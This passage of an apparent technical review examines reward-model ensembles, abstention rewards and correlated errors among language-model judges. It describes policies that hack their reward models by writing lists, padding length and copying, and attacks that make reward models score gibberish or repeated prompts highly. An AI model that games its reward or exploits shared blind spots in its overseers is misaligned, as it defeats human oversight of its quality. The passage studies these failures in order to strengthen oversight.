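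Pan and colleagues' own method makes the reward for abstaining depend on difficulty. During training, the model attempts each question eight times. If $p$ is the share of its answers, excluding abstentions, that are correct, the reward for abstaining is $1-2p$, which is positive for hard questions and negative for easy ones. This does not move the threshold, although Pan and colleagues present it as a correction to the fixed threshold. Answering earns $2p-1$ on average, so abstaining is still better exactly when $p$ is below one half. The method instead changes the strength of the incentive on either side of the threshold. If two of the eight attempts are correct, four are wrong and two are abstentions, it roughly doubles the incentive to abstain.

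Pan and colleagues tested TIAR on 31 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable or badly posed. It beat the fixed payoff on 17 of them by a measure that penalises both missed and needless abstentions. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because a fair coin would give at least 17 heads in 31 tosses about 36% of the time, and they trained each model only once. They also describe a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a risk level $t$ and the reward for abstaining is $2t-1$. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is exactly $t$, so a user who wants 99% certainty can set $t$ to 0.99.

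The payoff for abstaining also matters when a system learns from records of past decisions, such as which patients received a treatment. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a method that finds the policy that looks best, along with others that look nearly as good, and may abstain where one of these disagrees with it. Abstaining earns the value of a coin toss between treating and not treating, plus a bonus $b$. They prove that the shortfall from the best policy that never abstains shrinks like $1/(bn)$ for $n$ records, ignoring logarithms, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ when there is no bonus. The faster rate is a real gain only if whoever takes over the undecided cases, such as a doctor, does better than a coin toss by at least $b$.

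### What small environments leave out

In the digit test, the agent had tens of thousands of examples in which asking for help earned the same small reward. An assistant doing open-ended work has no such data for most of its safe options. Asking the owner may be easy one day and impossible the next, and the test with 1% of the data suggests that an agent will not favour asking for help when its ensemble's estimates of the value of help are uncertain. Mohammedalamen and colleagues also gave their agents exact knowledge of how actions change the world, an assumption they say most practical uses would have to relax.

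Small error rates also add up over long tasks, as they did with the exploding bandit. The most cautious digit policy asked for help on 2% of familiar images and failed to ask on 11% of images of clothing. If those rates carried over to longer tasks and the errors were independent, an agent would ask for help needlessly at least once in 64% of tasks with 50 familiar steps, and would fail to ask when it should at least once in 90% of tasks with 20 unfamiliar situations. Lavaland had only one new terrain, and the experimenters knew which it was. In open-ended tasks, familiar and unfamiliar situations are probably harder to tell apart, because almost every email or piece of code is new in some respect.

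Abstaining in these tests also changed nothing. A classifier that declines to label a shoe does no damage, and a language model that skips a question scores 0. But an assistant that stops halfway through moving an archive leaves half the photographs in each place, so the value models would have to score stopping as an action too. None of the tests let the agent influence the person who answered its questions. For written work, Wang and colleagues add that people may disagree about what counts as an error and how large the penalty should be.

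## Experiments with ensembles of reward models for language models

Most experiments with reward models for language models give the system no safe action to fall back on, unlike the experiments in the last section. The system searches for the highest-scoring answer and always returns one, even if every reward model rates every answer badly. These experiments therefore test worst-case and variance-penalised aggregation as objectives, and they bear on the agreement rule only indirectly. But they optimise against the value models much harder than the experiments in small environments did, because the search runs through thousands of candidate answers or training steps.

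### A large model in place of people

People can't judge every answer at every stage of a long search. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put a large "gold" reward model in their place and treated its scores as the truth. A test of this kind has four steps:

1. The gold model compares pairs of answers and labels the better one.
2. Smaller reward models, called proxies, learn from those labels.
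3. A language model raises its score under a proxy, through best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
4. The gold model scores the resulting answers at many points along the way.

The proxy score keeps rising. The gold score typically rises at first and then falls, and researchers call the fall over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues measured how far the search had gone by the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For best-of-n this is approximately

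$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 3.2 nats for the best of 64 answers and 8.4 for the best of 12,500. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n to produce both the gains and the losses, so the same figure doesn't mean the same pressure under the two methods. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but brought no measurable gain in the gold score. This suggests that the penalty helps mostly by keeping the policy from going too far.

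Researchers still use the design, with larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula also accounts for the amount of preference data, and it fits the results with an R² of 97% to 99% for both best-of-n and a method that reweights the policy directly. It describes how much a proxy improves when given more labels, and buying more labels is the obvious alternative to spending the same money on more proxies.

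Experiments that use a gold model as the standard cannot detect the gold model's own errors, because its scores define what counts as correct. If the gold model overrates long answers, a proxy that also overrates them is counted as accurate.

### Five reward models and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues used this design to test ensembles. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble contained five proxies that started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data. The proxies differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training examples. Coste and colleagues also ran the tests with 25% of the labels flipped, because human raters often disagree about a quarter of the time or more.

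The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Worst-case and variance-penalised scoring showed no over-optimisation, with or without flipped labels. Mean scoring showed over-optimisation only with flipped labels. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones.

Those percentages depend on where the gold model's zero is, so win rates are easier to interpret. With flipped labels, the gold model scored the worst-case ensemble's answer higher than a single proxy's answer 58.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the mean ensemble. Most of the benefit in that test therefore came from having five models, and very little from taking the lowest score.

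The choice of rule mattered more in reinforcement learning. With flipped labels and the smallest proxies, policies trained on the mean beat policies trained on a single proxy only 50.8% of the time, compared with 59.0% for policies trained with the variance penalty. With the largest proxies, the figures were 56.2% and 63.1%. Policies trained with the cautious rules still over-optimised somewhat without a KL penalty. A small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped this without notably reducing performance. With a single proxy, stopping it required a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

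Disagreement between the proxies helps to explain the difference. With flipped labels, variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% when the objective also penalised variance. So the policy trained on the mean drifted towards answers on which the proxies disagreed, presumably because some proxies overrated those answers.

An operator could not have avoided over-optimisation by picking the best proxy in advance. In one best-of-n test, the proxy with the worst loss on held-out data did not over-optimise, while others with better losses did. The ensemble also did not have to be large, since four members usually did about as well as five.

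Two features of the experiment favour the ensemble. First, the label errors were random. Coste and colleagues found over-optimisation hard to produce in best-of-n without flipping labels, and they flipped them at random. Random flips don't give every proxy the same error, as raters with a consistent bias would. Second, the experiment judged answers by their gold score, and a high gold score does not show that an answer is true. When a prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policies trained or selected with cautious scoring all named Seattle–Tacoma, but they put it 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away. The policy was too small to get the distance right.

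### Why a minimum needs a common zero

The minimum across raw scores is meaningless if each reward model sets its own zero, as discussed in the opening section. In this example, two reward models score two answers to the same prompt, first with a common zero and then with 10 added to all of Model 2's scores.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common zero: answer A | 4 | −4 | −4 | 16 |
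| Common zero: answer B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 shifted by 10: answer A | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Model 2 shifted by 10: answer B | 1 | 11 | 1 | 25 |

With a common zero, the minimum selects B because Model 2 gives A a very low score. After the shift, it selects A. Model 1 now always gives the lowest score, so Model 2's scores no longer affect the choice, even though the gaps between them are unchanged. The variance penalty also fails, because the models' scores now differ more for B than for A. The mean ranks the answers as before.

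Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this during training. Written as a loss to be minimised, their objective for a pair with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$ is

$$-\log P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) + \eta\,\big(r(y^+)+r(y^-)\big)^2$$

with $\eta = 0.01$. If the two scores differ by $\delta$, the added term is smallest when they are $\delta/2$ and $-\delta/2$, so zero falls midway between them. Each member then has roughly the same zero, which stands for an answer of middling quality among those the raters saw for that prompt. On a prompt outside the training data, a network has to extrapolate its zero along with everything else. Reward models that learn from ratings of single answers, such as labels for factual accuracy, don't need the correction.

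This zero suits aggregation but not the agreement rule, because the default might be much better or much worse than a typical training answer.

### Reward models with different pretraining

Coste and colleagues varied only the last stage of training, while Eisenstein and colleagues also varied pretraining. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using different random seeds and different samples of the pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each network five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They built some ensembles from five models that shared a pretrained network and others from five models that were pretrained separately.

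The reward models' scores were more independent when their pretraining differed. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice much higher than an average summary. By the scores of other models with the same pretraining, the improvement was about 89% as large, and by those of models with different pretraining, about 76%. Part of the apparent improvement was therefore an error that models with the same pretraining shared and models with different pretraining did not.

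The effect also appeared in the quality of the chosen outputs. On the TL;DR task, in which a model summarises Reddit posts, an ensemble of the largest reward models with different pretraining picked summaries that beat the starting policy's 90% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3% of the time, and single models averaged 85.3%. The ensembles scored each summary by the mean of their members' scores, and a larger reward model judged the wins.

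Cautious aggregation usually did worse than taking the mean. The table gives win rates against the starting policy for ensembles with different pretraining. These are for the best of 64 answers on summaries and the best of 32 on a helpful-assistant task.

| Task and size of reward model | Single | Mean | Mean − standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
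| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

The minimum beat the mean in only one row, for the smallest models on summaries, and Eisenstein and colleagues judge it inferior overall, but it beat a single model in every row. The rules differ by a few points at most, so a developer who wanted the minimum for safety reasons would give up little here. For ensembles that shared their pretraining, the loss could be larger relative to the gain from ensembling. On the assistant task with the smallest models, their minimum won 72.5%, slightly less than a single model.

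Reinforcement learning pushed the policy much further from its starting point, and over-optimisation appeared here. The next table shows the judge's average score on the assistant task with the smallest reward models, as the KL penalty weakens.

| Scoring rule | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean, different fine-tuning | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
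| Mean, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Mean − standard deviation, different pretraining | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Using different pretraining for the ensemble members helped a lot, but the score still fell eventually, and subtracting the standard deviation made the fall worse. With the two larger sizes, these ensembles showed no such fall under this judge.

The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it might have shared their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used the language model PaLM 2 as a judge, since it had not seen those comparisons. Ensembles still beat single models under this second judge, but there was more evidence of reward hacking. Win rates fell as policies moved further from their starting point, even for the largest reward models. Evaluating an ensemble with a model trained on the same data is likely to make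 the ensemble look better than it is.

### Hacks that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the trained policies' answers with the human preference data and found five habits that the ensemble had not prevented. All the tests used ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models that differed in pretraining, and averaged their scores.

On the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and raters were no more likely to prefer them. After training, about half of the ensemble policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. The preference data slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences. On a third task, which rewarded summaries of news articles for being factually consistent with the source, summaries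 instead became very short and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

Whether a veto would have helped probably depends on the case. Only three of the five members produced the list habit in policies trained on them individually. The other two may have been neutral toward lists or penalized them, and taking the minimum score could have prevented the habit only if at least one penalized them. On news summarization, every member led its policy to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, so there is little reason to expect that any of them would have penalized those changes. Ensembles improved results on that task only slightly, whatever their pretraining.

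Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by a known weakness of ensembles, which measure uncertainty fairly well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, suppose three reward models have learned that each extra unit of length is worth 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Their scores move further apart as an answer gets longer, but all three keep rising. The minimum therefore rises without limit at 0.8 per unit, and the mean minus the standard deviation does too, at 0.84 per unit. A variance penalty does eventually outweigh the mean reward, because variance grows with the square of length. With λ = 0.5 the best length is 37.5 units, but that number depends on λ and is unrelated to the length people want.

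Reward models from different developers might share fewer habits. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested something close to this by asking four language models from different families whether each answer to a school mathematics problem was correct. The reward was the average log-probability of "Yes". Averaging logarithms gives each evaluator a partial veto. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the combined probability is 0.29, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary average. Training ran more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but the varied evaluators did not prevent reward hacking. After an initial improvement, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model in training was itself one of the four evaluators, which may have made the reward easier to exploit.

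### Why the two studies differ

Coste and colleagues were much more optimistic about ensembles than Eisenstein and colleagues. The number of candidates in best-of-n can't explain this, because Coste and colleagues searched much harder, choosing from 12,500 answers, while Eisenstein and colleagues chose from at most 64.

The source of the labels probably matters most. In one study, a gold model supplied the labels and was later used to evaluate the results, and the main flaw in the data was random error. Five proxies that fit random errors in different ways will tend to give the results different scores, and a minimum or a variance penalty works when the scores differ. In the other study, the labels came from people, who have consistent biases, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. Every reward model can learn such a bias and exaggerate it in the same direction.

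The studies also trained their policies differently. Coste and colleagues usually ran 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning and recorded divergence during training, while Eisenstein and colleagues ran 20,000 steps for each strength of the KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a policy measured partway through training may not have found the best-scoring answers at its current divergence, so hacks may not have appeared yet. Coste and colleagues did extend one test to 10,000 steps, and their ensembles stayed stable.

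The two studies' results on the value of caution are closer than their conclusions suggest. Taking the ensemble's minimum score did relatively well for Coste and colleagues with small proxies and noisy labels, and for Eisenstein and colleagues with their smallest models on summaries. In both cases, each member probably made large errors that the others didn't share. As the members improve, these errors shrink, and the lowest score increasingly comes from an unlucky estimate rather than a real problem with the output.

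*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses the same contrast theoretically. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, the gold reward from optimising their mean approaches the best achievable. The gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models, so quadrupling the ensemble halves it. If the models inherit a common error from the same base model, the gap levels off above zero, however many models are added. The size of that common error in practice has to be measured.

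### When disagreement marks a bad answer

A variance penalty relies on reward models disagreeing more about answers they have misjudged. Early evidence went against this. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that a reward-model ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Asking people to label the examples the models disagreed about most was no better than asking them to label random ones.

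Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that disagreement between reward models is a useful warning of a poor answer only when the disagreement is large. They trained two reward models with different random seeds and compared their disagreement with the score of a 70-billion-parameter gold model. On ordinary answers from a language model, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement predicted almost nothing about quality. On extreme answers generated to provoke disagreement, it was −0.70. Mild disagreement is mostly noise, and penalising it makes training noisier.

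This favours a threshold rule, which blocks an action only when the differences between models are large. The agreement rule with a tolerance, described in the opening section, is a rule of this kind. A variance penalty also lowers an action's score for small differences, though only slightly because it squares them.

To produce the extreme answers, Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to attack a reward model. The attacker earned

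$$R_1(y) - \lambda R_2(y)$$

where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is a second reward model's score, and $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12 in the search for good settings. It earned this only if the target rated the answer above the starting policy's average, and otherwise received a much lower reward. Bukharin and colleagues then compared each attack with an ordinary answer and asked human judges which was better. The attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacking answer and the judges preferred the other.

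| Reward model under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% |

The reward models had different weaknesses. Skywork gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to answers without punctuation. Attacks on Skywork transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

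These results are encouraging for a veto, since a second model gave low scores to answers that the first wrongly scored high. But the attacker's reward guaranteed much of that, because it was higher when the second model's score was low. The method would therefore tend to miss answers that both models wrongly scored high, which Bukharin and colleagues list as a limitation. The experiment shows that even very large reward models make many errors that other models don't share, but it doesn't estimate how many errors they have in common.

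Bukharin and colleagues used the attacks as training data instead of keeping the second model as a permanent check. They added about 1,000 pairs, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an attacking one, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. Policies trained on the improved model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. In the test with a gold model, these policies did at least as well as policies trained on an ensemble's mean or on its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The gain was mostly in stability, as the best score during training rose only slightly. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

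An ensemble can thus be used to find errors before deployment. Repairing those errors has an advantage over a veto, since a repaired reward model no longer blocks anything because of the old error. But repair also removes the disagreement that reveals errors. Once the models agree that repeated prompts and gibberish are bad, more of the remaining errors are ones on which the models agree.

### Measuring doubt with a single model

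If members of an ensemble fail to notice that an answer is unlike anything in their training data, a developer can try to measure unfamiliarity directly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, did this with one reward model and a small extra network. The extra network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. It does this well for familiar answers and badly for strange ones, so its error measures strangeness. If $T(y)$ is the representation and $P(y)$ the prediction, the system picks the answer with the highest

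$$\hat r(y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(y)-T(y)\rVert^2$$

They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a small language model. The extra network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the accuracy at 512 answers and, in brackets, the best accuracy at any number of answers up to 512.

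| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

The penalty undid most of the damage on GSM8K. In one example, the reward model had ranked a wordy wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The correct answer that took first place followed the required format, which the wrong answer had ignored. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a preference for answers in the usual format.

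On the other two sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model. If accuracy is only 1.7% after a search through 512 answers, the reward model is selecting for wrong ones. Penalizing strange answers cannot make such a model reliable, and the operator would need other evidence to learn that it should be ignored. Yu and colleagues tested the penalty with a single reward model, so their comparison does not show how an ensemble would have done.

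Versions of the extra network that reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately were worse at picking answers, apparently because they had also learned to reproduce the representations of strange answers. Accuracy at 512 answers never rose above 74.9% when random features replaced the reward model's own. The penalty therefore depends on how the reward model's features capture similarity between answers, and any gaps in those features carry over to it.

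Hahami and colleagues argue that a reward model should return a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a model that predicts a series of quantiles, from the lowest plausible score to the highest. A wide range means the score is unreliable. They check the quantiles against held-out data and widen or narrow the range until it contains the true rating about 90% of the time.

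To test this, they used each method to select the half of the test answers whose scores it rated most reliable, then measured how well those scores predicted the actual ratings. On the HelpSteer dataset, their method reached an R² of 0.543, compared with 0.395 for an ensemble of separately trained networks and 0.357 for a random half. The gap was similar on a second dataset, UltraFeedback (0.794, 0.632 and 0.563). By this measure, an ensemble's disagreement was a weak guide to reliability, but it did better on squared error. On UltraFeedback, the average squared error was 0.47 for the half selected by the ensemble, 1.48 for a random half and 0.38 for the new method.

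All the test answers came from the same datasets as the training answers. Reward hacking happens when a policy moves away from such data, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a range calibrated on familiar answers may be too narrow for unfamiliar ones. They report less reward hacking in their abstract, but their experiments measure only the prediction of ratings, and they leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work.

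Their proposed training method also differs from pessimism. Reinforcement learning usually compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. In their example, an erratic answer gets a score of 20 and pulls the group's average up to 9, so a good answer with a score of 8 counts as below average and the policy learns to avoid it. Their remedy is to multiply each answer's deviation from the average by

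$$\frac{\text{variance of real quality}}{\text{variance of real quality} + \text{noise in this score}}$$

If the variance of real quality is 4 and the variance of the noise is 36, the erratic answer keeps only a tenth of its influence. It still counts as better than average, so the policy moves slightly towards it. A pessimistic rule would lower its score and could make the policy move away from it instead. Reducing the weight of doubtful scores makes learning steadier, but doesn't let any single reviewer or model veto an answer.

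### A claim that caution makes hacking worse

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a cautious first stage of training can lead to more reward hacking in a later one. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on a fixed set of preferences with direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts the policy without a separate reward model. They made versions with different values of β, a setting that controls how strongly this training holds the policy to its starting point. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three small reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K.

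| β | Reported damage | Disagreement in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Damage rises with β, and Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with a p-value below 0.05. But with three conditions, a perfect rising order would occur by chance one time in six. The fitted curve doesn't support the trend either, because it has three adjustable parameters and passes through three points, as they point out.

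The damage measure has a more serious problem. It divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their own starting values, subtracts the second result from the first, and adds up only the positive gaps. A positive gap means that the proxy has grown faster than accuracy. But the gap was negative for most of the training, and for the lowest β it reached −3 million, probably because the formula divided by a number close to zero. If the first measurement found no correct answers, the formula would divide by about one ten-millionth, and a later accuracy of 36% would produce a gap of around −3 million. Negative gaps don't count towards the measure, however large they are.

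The proposed explanation doesn't fit the data well either. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the policy's output less varied, which pushes its answers into regions that the reward models' training data covers poorly. But the output's entropy, a standard measure of variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three conditions, and the answers moved closer to the training data as β rose. The paper's mathematical argument doesn't support the explanation, because its proposition states that entropy falls or stays level as β rises, while the derivation in the appendix concludes that entropy rises or stays level.

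β also sets the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the three conditions differ in both stages of training. To isolate the effect of a cautious first stage, an experimenter would have to hold the second stage fixed, repeat each condition with several random seeds, and report accuracy directly.

Even if the result held up, it would not be evidence against requiring agreement. It concerns caution in the sense of staying close to an earlier policy, and the second stage maximised the ensemble's mean. The three reward models disagreed somewhat more in the conditions with more reported damage, but the training did not use that disagreement. A worst-case or variance-penalised second stage would have tested cautious aggregation, but Sahoo and colleagues did not run one.

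## Measurements of whether models share the same errors

Some of the hacks that survived the reward-model ensembles exploited errors that every member had learned. An agreement rule works less well the more often its models share errors. Suppose each of five value models wrongly approves 5% of bad actions. If their mistakes are independent, all five approve about 3 in 10 million bad actions (0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003). Now suppose a common cause, such as a bias in the training data, makes all five wrongly approve the same 2% of bad actions, and their other mistakes are independent. Each model is still wrong 5% of the time, but all five now approve about 2% of bad actions, roughly 64,000 times as many. Adding five more models with the same weakness would leave that figure at about 2%.

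### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, 71 language models had answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. Pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions they both missed, while random choices among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

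Having the same developer raised this agreement by only 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first, where the equation Kim and colleagues fitted gives 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A few pairs gave almost identical wrong answers for no obvious reason. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

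Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Their measure corrects for agreement that accuracy alone would produce. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The measure is

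$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

so a pair that agrees on 91% of questions scores 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy even between models from different developers, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise.

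Similarity also affects how models grade each other. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of a Llama model's. The Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions against the small Qwen model's 41%. Kim and colleagues attribute this kind of error to judges accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A value model built on the same sort of network as the system it oversees may therefore tend to approve that system's mistakes.

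More similar errors don't necessarily make better models riskier as a pair. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they are both wrong on a share

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

of cases. With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.2, that is 7.2%. With error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, it is 5.5%. The more accurate pair makes fewer joint errors, but the second model catches only 45% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 64% for the weaker pair.

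*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found similar results with 15 newer models and 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If models this accurate had made independent errors, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The models' answers also clustered more by ability than by company.

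### What a unanimous answer is worth

Unlike a majority vote, the strictest agreement rule cannot overrule a dissenting model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tests unanimity more directly. Nine language models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct.

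All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and were right on 290 of them (91%). Kohli calculates that unanimous answers from nine independent judges as accurate as these models would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of these they all chose the same wrong label.

| | Kohli: sentence pairs | Manrique and colleagues: law |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 9 | 15 |
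| Best single model right | 71.8% | 90.5% |
| Majority vote right | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Questions with a unanimous answer | 31.9% | 31–33% |
| Unanimous answers that were right | 90.9% | at least 95% |

The law figures in the last two rows are ranges because all 15 models were wrong on five questions, and they may or may not have chosen the same wrong option on each.

In Kohli's test, the majority vote made 280 errors and the unanimity rule would have made 29, so unanimity helps even when errors are strongly correlated. But the system would have left two thirds of the questions unanswered. Some of the gain probably comes from abstaining rather than from using several models, since one good model would also do better if it answered only the third of questions where its confidence was highest.

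Dependence between models also helps an agreement rule by raising coverage. If the 15 models in the law test had succeeded independently, all of them would have been right on only 1% of questions. They were all right on 31%, mostly because questions that are easy for one model tend to be easy for the others. An ensemble of independent models would make very few joint errors but would hardly ever act.

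Some apparent errors come from the test rather than the models. Of the five law questions that every model missed, one relied on a document the models had not seen, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a point that legal scholars dispute. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, so an answer marked wrong was sometimes one that a large minority of people had given.

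Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all the models in a much larger group fail on the same question. The 67 models came from 21 providers and ranged from leading systems to small open ones. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). In separate tests, the rate was 7.9% for programming tasks and 12.7% for graduate science questions without answer options.

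How often models share errors depends heavily on the format of the question. If 67 models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would almost certainly be right. On an open-ended question, all of them can be wrong without giving the same wrong answer. A verdict on a proposed action has only two options, so models that are all wrong necessarily agree.

### Why correlation between pairs is not enough

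Developers often check whether models are independent by measuring the correlation between each pair's errors. Chen proved that these pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a group of three or more models all fail together. The table illustrates why with two ensembles of three value models, each judging the same four bad actions. It lists which models wrongly approve each action.

| Bad action | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
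|---|---|---|
| A | Models 1 and 2 | Models 1, 2 and 3 |
| B | Models 1 and 3 | Model 1 |
| C | Models 2 and 3 | Model 2 |
| D | None | Model 3 |

In both ensembles, every model wrongly approves two actions, and every pair of models shares exactly one mistake. All pairwise correlations are zero. Yet a unanimity rule blocks every bad action with the first ensemble and allows action A with the second.

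The gap also appears in real data. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the pairwise correlations on the mathematics problems, and it predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of them. A more detailed version, with a separate correlation for every pair, predicted 2.3%. The observed rate was more than twice either prediction. All the models failed on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain (the 90% interval for the ratio of the observed rate to the first prediction is 1.7 to 3.4). An earlier version of Chen's analysis exaggerated the gap because it used a cruder measure of correlation, which gave a prediction of 0.16%.

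### The effective number of judges

Pairwise correlation is more useful when a system averages its models' scores. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab use a standard formula from survey statistics. If $J$ judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

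independent judges would. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent ones. An unlimited number would be worth only 1.67, because the formula approaches $1/\rho$.

In Kohli's test the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96 on average. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers.

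The effective number can't be used to estimate how often all the judges are wrong. In the example of five models with a common cause, the correlation is also 0.39 and the effective number is 1.96. Treating the ensemble as 1.96 independent models would imply that it wrongly approves 0.05¹·⁹⁶, or 0.28%, of bad actions, but the true figure is 2%. For Kohli's panel, the same calculation gives 8.6%, but the judges were all wrong on 5.1% of pairs. Because the estimate can be too low or too high, anyone relying on unanimity has to measure joint errors directly.

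### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

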